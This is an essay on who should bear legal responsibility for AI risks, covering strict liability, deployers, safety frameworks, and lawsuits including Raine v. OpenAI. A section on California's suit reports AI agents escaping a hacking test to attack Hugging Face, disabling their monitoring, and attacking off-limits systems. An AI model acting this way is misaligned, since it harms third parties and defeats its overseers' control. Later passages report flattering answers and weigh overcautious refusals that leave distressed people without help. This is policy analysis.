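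## How far should developers be responsible for the risks they name?

Responsibility for a risk involves three questions: who must reduce it, who pays if it causes harm, and who decides how much of it is acceptable. The answers can differ. A carmaker has to fit working brakes, the driver's insurer pays for most crashes, and the government sets the safety standards. AI disclosure laws mainly require developers to describe how they handle severe risks, so people are now arguing over these questions in courts and legislatures.

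### How the GPT-4 card divided the work

In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI took on much of the work of reducing risk. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored for abuse, and warned, suspended or banned users who kept breaking its rules. But it wrote that preventing overreliance, where people trust a model too much, "especially depends on downstream interventions by developers", meaning deployers, the businesses that build products on its model. It urged them to document their systems' limits, avoid implying that the model is human, consider how its tone and apparent personality affect people, and tell users to check its answers.

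This advice makes sense when the deployer knows more than the developer. A company that sells a tutoring app, for example, knows that its users are children and controls what they see on the screen. But OpenAI both developed and deployed ChatGPT, its best-known product, so the advice also applied to OpenAI.

Some risks also depended on people with no connection to OpenAI. The tester who used GPT-4 to find alternatives to a leukaemia drug tried to buy one from a supplier that insisted on a university or laboratory address. The compound still reached the tester's home, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether the supplier had recognised a genuine researcher or made a mistake. OpenAI warned that several banks might consult GPT-4 about the same economic dangers and all make the same error. A financial regulator might notice the shared error, but no single bank would.

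OpenAI's system card addresses who decides how much risk is acceptable by calling for "anticipatory planning and governance" and for research into how the public could help decide how models should behave. It also proposes that, above some safety-critical threshold, a developer should need assurance that its model is safe enough. It doesn't say who should set the threshold, and in the meantime OpenAI itself decided to launch. The card doesn't discuss who should pay for harm.

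### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would make developers pay for most of the harm their models cause. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he identifies a weakness in negligence law, the usual basis for injury claims. An injured person must show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution, but outsiders often don't know which precautions were available, and courts are badly placed to judge whether a company should have trained a model at all.

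Weil therefore proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, and Weil would extend it to training and deploying advanced AI. Suppose a release would earn a developer $50 million and cause outsiders an expected $80 million of harm. Under negligence law, a developer that took every reasonable precaution could release the model at a profit. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $30 million, so it would have a reason to wait or find a safer design.

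No lawsuit can make a company pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that arise from the same kind of danger, even if nobody acted maliciously. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion more than the company could pay. The expected cost that courts could not collect is $10 million. If the run also has a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, a court could add $1 billion to the damages for that accident. The developer would then face that $10 million as an expected cost before starting the run. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine their safety work.

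The calculation is sound, but nobody knows the probabilities it requires. If two experts' estimates of the chance of disaster differ by a factor of 100, so will the damages they recommend. Insurers would have the same difficulty. Brundage and colleagues, whose paper Weil contributed to, want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks.

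Strict liability may also lead a developer to hold back a model that does more good than harm, because the developer would have to pay for all the harm but would earn only part of what the model is worth to users. Supporters of strict liability can reply that the developer, unlike a stranger injured by the model, can raise its prices or ask for a subsidy.

### Should deployers and users share the burden?

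OpenAI has argued in court that the person who misuses a model is responsible for the result. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence against a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company told the court that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

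A developer that lists violence as a risk in a system card knows that some users will be violent, but not which ones. If it had to pay for every crime that a user discussed with its chatbot, it would have a strong reason to report far more private conversations to the police and to refuse requests from novelists and historians as well as criminals.

Deployers and users can't change how a developer trained its model, and they often can't see the model's faults. Anthropic's cards show that a developer may correct a model's answers about self-harm through instructions in its own app, but other companies' apps don't contain those instructions. If each party can blame another, an injured person may get nothing from any of them.

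Developers could fix part of this by stating how responsibility is divided between them and deployers. A card could give the model's failure rate without any special instructions, the instructions that lowered it, and the uses the developer considers unsuitable. Deployers would have little excuse for ignoring this information if the card included it, and developers could hardly blame them if it didn't.

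### Should governments set the limits?

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, argues that governments should be able to license the development of exceptionally capable AI systems and halt it in response to worrying abilities. One reason it gives is that companies in a race have an incentive to cut corners on safety. A developer that delays a model on its own loses customers, and the public may get little protection if a rival releases something similar a month later.

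Developers' own policies show how strong competitive pressure is. In a footnote to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI quoted its charter, which promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. But in April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had a similar clause in the October 2024 version of its framework and said that it would then also press the US government to regulate.

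A company can reasonably include a clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival offers the same dangerous ability without them, since its own safeguards then achieve less. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) raised this concern in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* after finding that several of the 12 frameworks they examined measured risk relative to competitors.

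Stelling and colleagues also found that companies rarely commit to a defined level of acceptable risk. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median total was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. The scores measure written promises, and a company may behave better than its policy requires. Even so, developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders can't tell what they decided. A developer can also interpret its promises after making them, as OpenAI did in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, according to Fortune (2026).

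Opponents of government limits point out that officials know less than developers and move more slowly, and that one country's rules don't bind companies elsewhere. A government may also want AI developed quickly, as the American attempt to limit state AI laws suggests. A regulator could manage its lack of knowledge by setting the maximum risk and making the developer prove, to auditors with access to confidential evidence, that its model stays below it. Foreign competition is harder to deal with. A country can apply its limits to every model sold there, as the EU does, but it can't stop a developer from training a dangerous model abroad.

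### Would heavy duties crush small and open-weight developers?

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and start-up founder, opposed SB 1047 in Fortune in August 2024. The California bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Li objected that it would hold the original developer liable for what other people did with its model, which no developer can fully predict. She also thought that requiring developers to be able to shut a model down would make companies reluctant to share their weights, which would hurt university researchers, who depend on shared models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

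In a letter on California's next attempt to regulate AI, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to exempt smaller developers and spare them "a liability regime that pushes them out of California". It also asked California to treat large developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

A fixed duty falls hardest on the smallest firms, because a safety team of ten people costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. But an exemption based on a company's size doesn't account for how dangerous its models are. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, and once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor their conversations with it or take it back.

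Legislators can answer much of this by tying developers' duties to what their models can do. A student who adapts a small model for writing poetry would have almost no duties. Even a company with few employees would have to test a model that can attack well-protected computer systems before releasing its weights. Some open-weight developers would still be unable to release their best models, which people who value open research would consider a serious loss.

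### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the suit was the first of its kind against the company. The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family, helped him plan his death and offered to write a suicide note.

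The Raines' *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* contains seven claims. Four accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn users, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are unfair competition, wrongful death, and a claim for what Adam suffered. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that, to prove defective design, the Raines argue ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

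OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, which also limit the company's liability. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", ThePrint reports. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, Edelson also said that OpenAI had twice changed its rules to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm.

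Either side could use the hundred referrals. They are evidence that a safeguard was working, but also that the system kept detecting danger while the conversations continued for months.

In their lawsuit against OpenAI, the Raines cite the company's GPT-5 system card, published 19 days before they sued. The card compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. The Raines point out that GPT-4o scored perfectly on refusing self-harm instructions when OpenAI asked it single questions, but scored only 73.5% on tests with longer conversations. This supports their claim that OpenAI's earlier testing was too easy. It doesn't prove that OpenAI knew this while Adam was alive, because the card came out four months after his death. The harder test also wasn't designed to measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

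Earlier cards are better evidence of what OpenAI could foresee. In 2023, OpenAI's list of harmful content that testers had drawn out of GPT-4-early began with "advice or encouragement for self harm behaviors". In August 2024, eight months before Adam died, OpenAI warned in the GPT-4o card that users might become emotionally reliant on the model. *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024) reported this to newspaper readers within days. These warnings weaken the misuse defence, because Californian law generally excuses a manufacturer only for misuse that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen. OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and the warnings don't establish that it did.

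OpenAI's legal responsibility depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because strict product liability applies only to products. OpenAI argues that it provides a service. The families suing it reply that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are design defects. Judge Ethan Schulman is handling 33 coordinated lawsuits that raise the question, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes *Raine* among them. In an earlier case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

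If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the families can still argue negligence, but they will have to show what OpenAI should have done differently. OpenAI's test results would then matter even more, because they show which problems the company had measured and how much it later reduced them.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models when hundreds of its agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. KQED reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG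 Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He relies on two broad laws that were not written for AI, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, which are conditions that endanger the community. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from practices he considers dangerous.

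In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta uses OpenAI's own warnings and assurances against it. He calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that it had appropriate safeguards, including close monitoring and secure test environments. He argues that these assurances were misleading. According to the complaint, OpenAI left safeguards off its experimental models and missed or ignored signs weeks before the break-in that agents had escaped. Bonta adds that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

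Bonta's complaint also cites two documents that OpenAI published after the break-in, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). One is an October disclosure that agents inside the company could disable their monitoring. The other is a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. These documents can't show what OpenAI knew in July, so they are more relevant to Bonta's argument that the danger continues and a court needs to intervene.

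OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. If the whole industry has the problem, that is a good argument for rules that cover every developer, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI for the harm its own agents did.

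Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users makes little sense in this case, because OpenAI trained the models, ran them and gave them their task, and Hugging Face had agreed to none of it. The case also complicates the argument that small developers mainly need protection from regulation, because many of them keep their models on Hugging Face and so needed protection from a larger developer.

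The break-in closely resembles the smaller accidents for which Weil would award punitive damages, because a similar loss of control by a more capable model could do far more harm. Bonta instead asks for OpenAI's profits, which are easier to calculate than the chance of a catastrophe but may be much smaller or larger than the risk the company took.

### Does a warning show care or prove knowledge?

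Disclosing a risk in a system card can both hurt and help a developer sued for negligence, because the law treats foreseeability and reasonable care as separate questions. The injured person must show that the developer could have foreseen the harm, which is easier if the developer named the risk in its card. The developer can answer that it acted reasonably, and the tests and safeguards described in the same card may support that defense. A court would then look at what the developer did between naming the risk and the injury.

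The more specific a warning is, the stronger the evidence that the developer should have expected the harm. "AI could help hackers" gives a court almost no basis for deciding whether OpenAI should have expected its own agents to attack Hugging Face. The Astra card's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked off-limits systems when a hacking task was too hard is far more specific. If OpenAI had similar results before July, they would be much stronger evidence than ten years of general warnings.

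A developer can also name a risk in a card without warning the people who face it. In his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks, who says that ChatGPT drew him into delusions, accuses OpenAI of releasing it "without a single warning to consumers". The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, told reporters that his son would never have touched ChatGPT if he had known of a risk. Both complaints could be true even if OpenAI had described such risks at length in documents that few customers read.

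Under prescription drug law, a drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who then advises them. A system card could work similarly for a hospital or software company that has experts to read it. A teenager using ChatGPT at home has no expert to pass on the warning, so OpenAI would have to put it in the product. Even a clear warning might not help much, because someone in a crisis may be unable to act on it.

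### Does liability make developers less candid?

Developers have some reason to fear that what they disclose will be used against them in court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Florida has brought a separate case, and PPC Land reports that its complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that GPT-4o's answers had become skewed towards flattery. After this, a lawyer may well advise the company to describe the next fault more vaguely.

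So far, the public record shows no obvious retreat from disclosure. Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published its August 2025 model's poor scores on mental health conversations. After the Hugging Face break-in, it published the Astra card with detailed results on misaligned behaviour. This evidence has a large gap, because nobody outside the company knows what it chose to leave out. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, it may be less open with prosecutors, although companies under investigation often disclose only what they must.

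Staying silent about a risk is also a poor defence once a legal case begins. The other side can usually obtain internal test results, and a jury may think worse of a company that hid a fault than of one that published it. Pusateri relied on OpenAI's published reports to defend the company, so publishing them has some legal value.

The type of liability affects a developer's incentive to test for risks. When a claim depends on what the developer knew, it can benefit from not running the test. Under strict liability, it would pay whether or not it knew, so it would gain more from finding the fault early. This is an underrated argument for Weil's proposal, but an incomplete one, because a frank system card could still help someone prove that a fault existed or that it caused an injury.

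### What would a safe harbour change?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose one for outsiders who test models or audit companies in good faith, if auditors follow established best practice. Researchers could then look for dangerous faults with less fear of a lawsuit. They also warn against leaving a "liability gap". Protecting the tester wouldn't stop an injured user from suing the developer.

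A second kind would protect developers in return for disclosure. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developer publishes a model card and the model's design specification. The protection wouldn't cover reckless or wilful misconduct. This exchange is sensible where a trained professional can check the answer. The bill wouldn't apply in *Raine*, because Adam wasn't a professional using ChatGPT on a client's behalf.

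Legislators could also bar the use of honest disclosures as evidence of fault. California already has a similar but limited rule for safety improvements. An injured person can't use an improvement made after the injury to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise delay making one. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, the parental controls that OpenAI announced after the Raines sued could be evidence that a safer design was possible.

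Extending that rule to everything in a system card would go too far. A developer could publish its worst finding deep in a long card, do nothing about it, and then prevent victims from mentioning it in court. A narrower rule could protect test results that a developer published promptly and voluntarily and then acted on, but not false assurances. Under such a rule, the Raines might lose the comparison in the GPT-5 card as evidence but keep OpenAI's internal records, while Bonta's deception claim would survive because it alleges false assurances.

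### Who should answer for bad advice about self-harm?

Suppose a small company builds a homework app on a large developer's model. According to the model's system card, about 10% of its replies in simulated self-harm conversations broke the developer's rules, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company wrote its own instructions for the model and didn't test them. A 15-year-old using the app then receives advice that contributes to a serious injury.

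| Position | Who must reduce the risk | Who pays the family | Who decides how many failures are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers bear most of it | The developer | The developer, even if it was careful | The developer, knowing that it will pay for failures |
| Deployers and users share it | The developer trains the model and reports its faults; the app company tests the app for teenagers; parents supervise | Each company according to its fault | The two companies, partly by contract |
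| Governments set the limits | Both companies, up to a legal standard | Mainly whoever fell below the standard | The government |
| Light duties for small and open-weight developers | The large developer; the app company does what it can afford | The large developer if it was at fault; otherwise perhaps nobody | Mostly the companies |

Strict liability gives this family the best chance of payment, but it works less well for self-harm than for a break-in. Many people who are already in danger talk to chatbots, and it is often hard to tell whether a conversation made things worse. A developer that expected to pay whenever such a conversation ended badly might train its model to give a hotline number and stop talking. That could lower the developer's legal costs but leave people without a conversation that would have helped them.

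Sharing responsibility fits the facts better, because both companies could have prevented the injury. But sharing works only if the app company knew what it needed to do, so the developer should have told it that the 10% figure came from the model without special instructions, and which instructions had lowered that figure. It would be unreasonable to expect much of the 15-year-old. Parents can set limits, but they can't supervise conversations they don't know about, and Habib's father said his family had never worried about ChatGPT.

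A government could set a maximum failure rate in long conversations, and a maximum rate of needless refusals so that models couldn't pass by refusing to talk. The regulator would have to keep changing the test conversations, or developers would train their models to pass those specific ones. Brundage and colleagues already include facilitating self-harm among the risks auditors should examine.

Exempting the app company because it is small would be hard to defend to the family. The company chose to sell to children, and it could have run a few hundred published test conversations through its app at little cost. The exemption is easier to defend for a volunteer who shares a general-purpose model that someone else later turns into a homework app.

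For this risk, it seems fairest to hold both companies to a legal standard and require payment from whichever fell below it or concealed its results. The developer should have the heavier duty, because it can improve the model for every app at once. If both companies met the standard and the model still gave the advice, the developer should probably pay, since it can spread the cost across all its customers and the family can't. But payment should require proof that the advice contributed to the injury, so that a developer isn't liable simply because its model kept talking to someone in distress.
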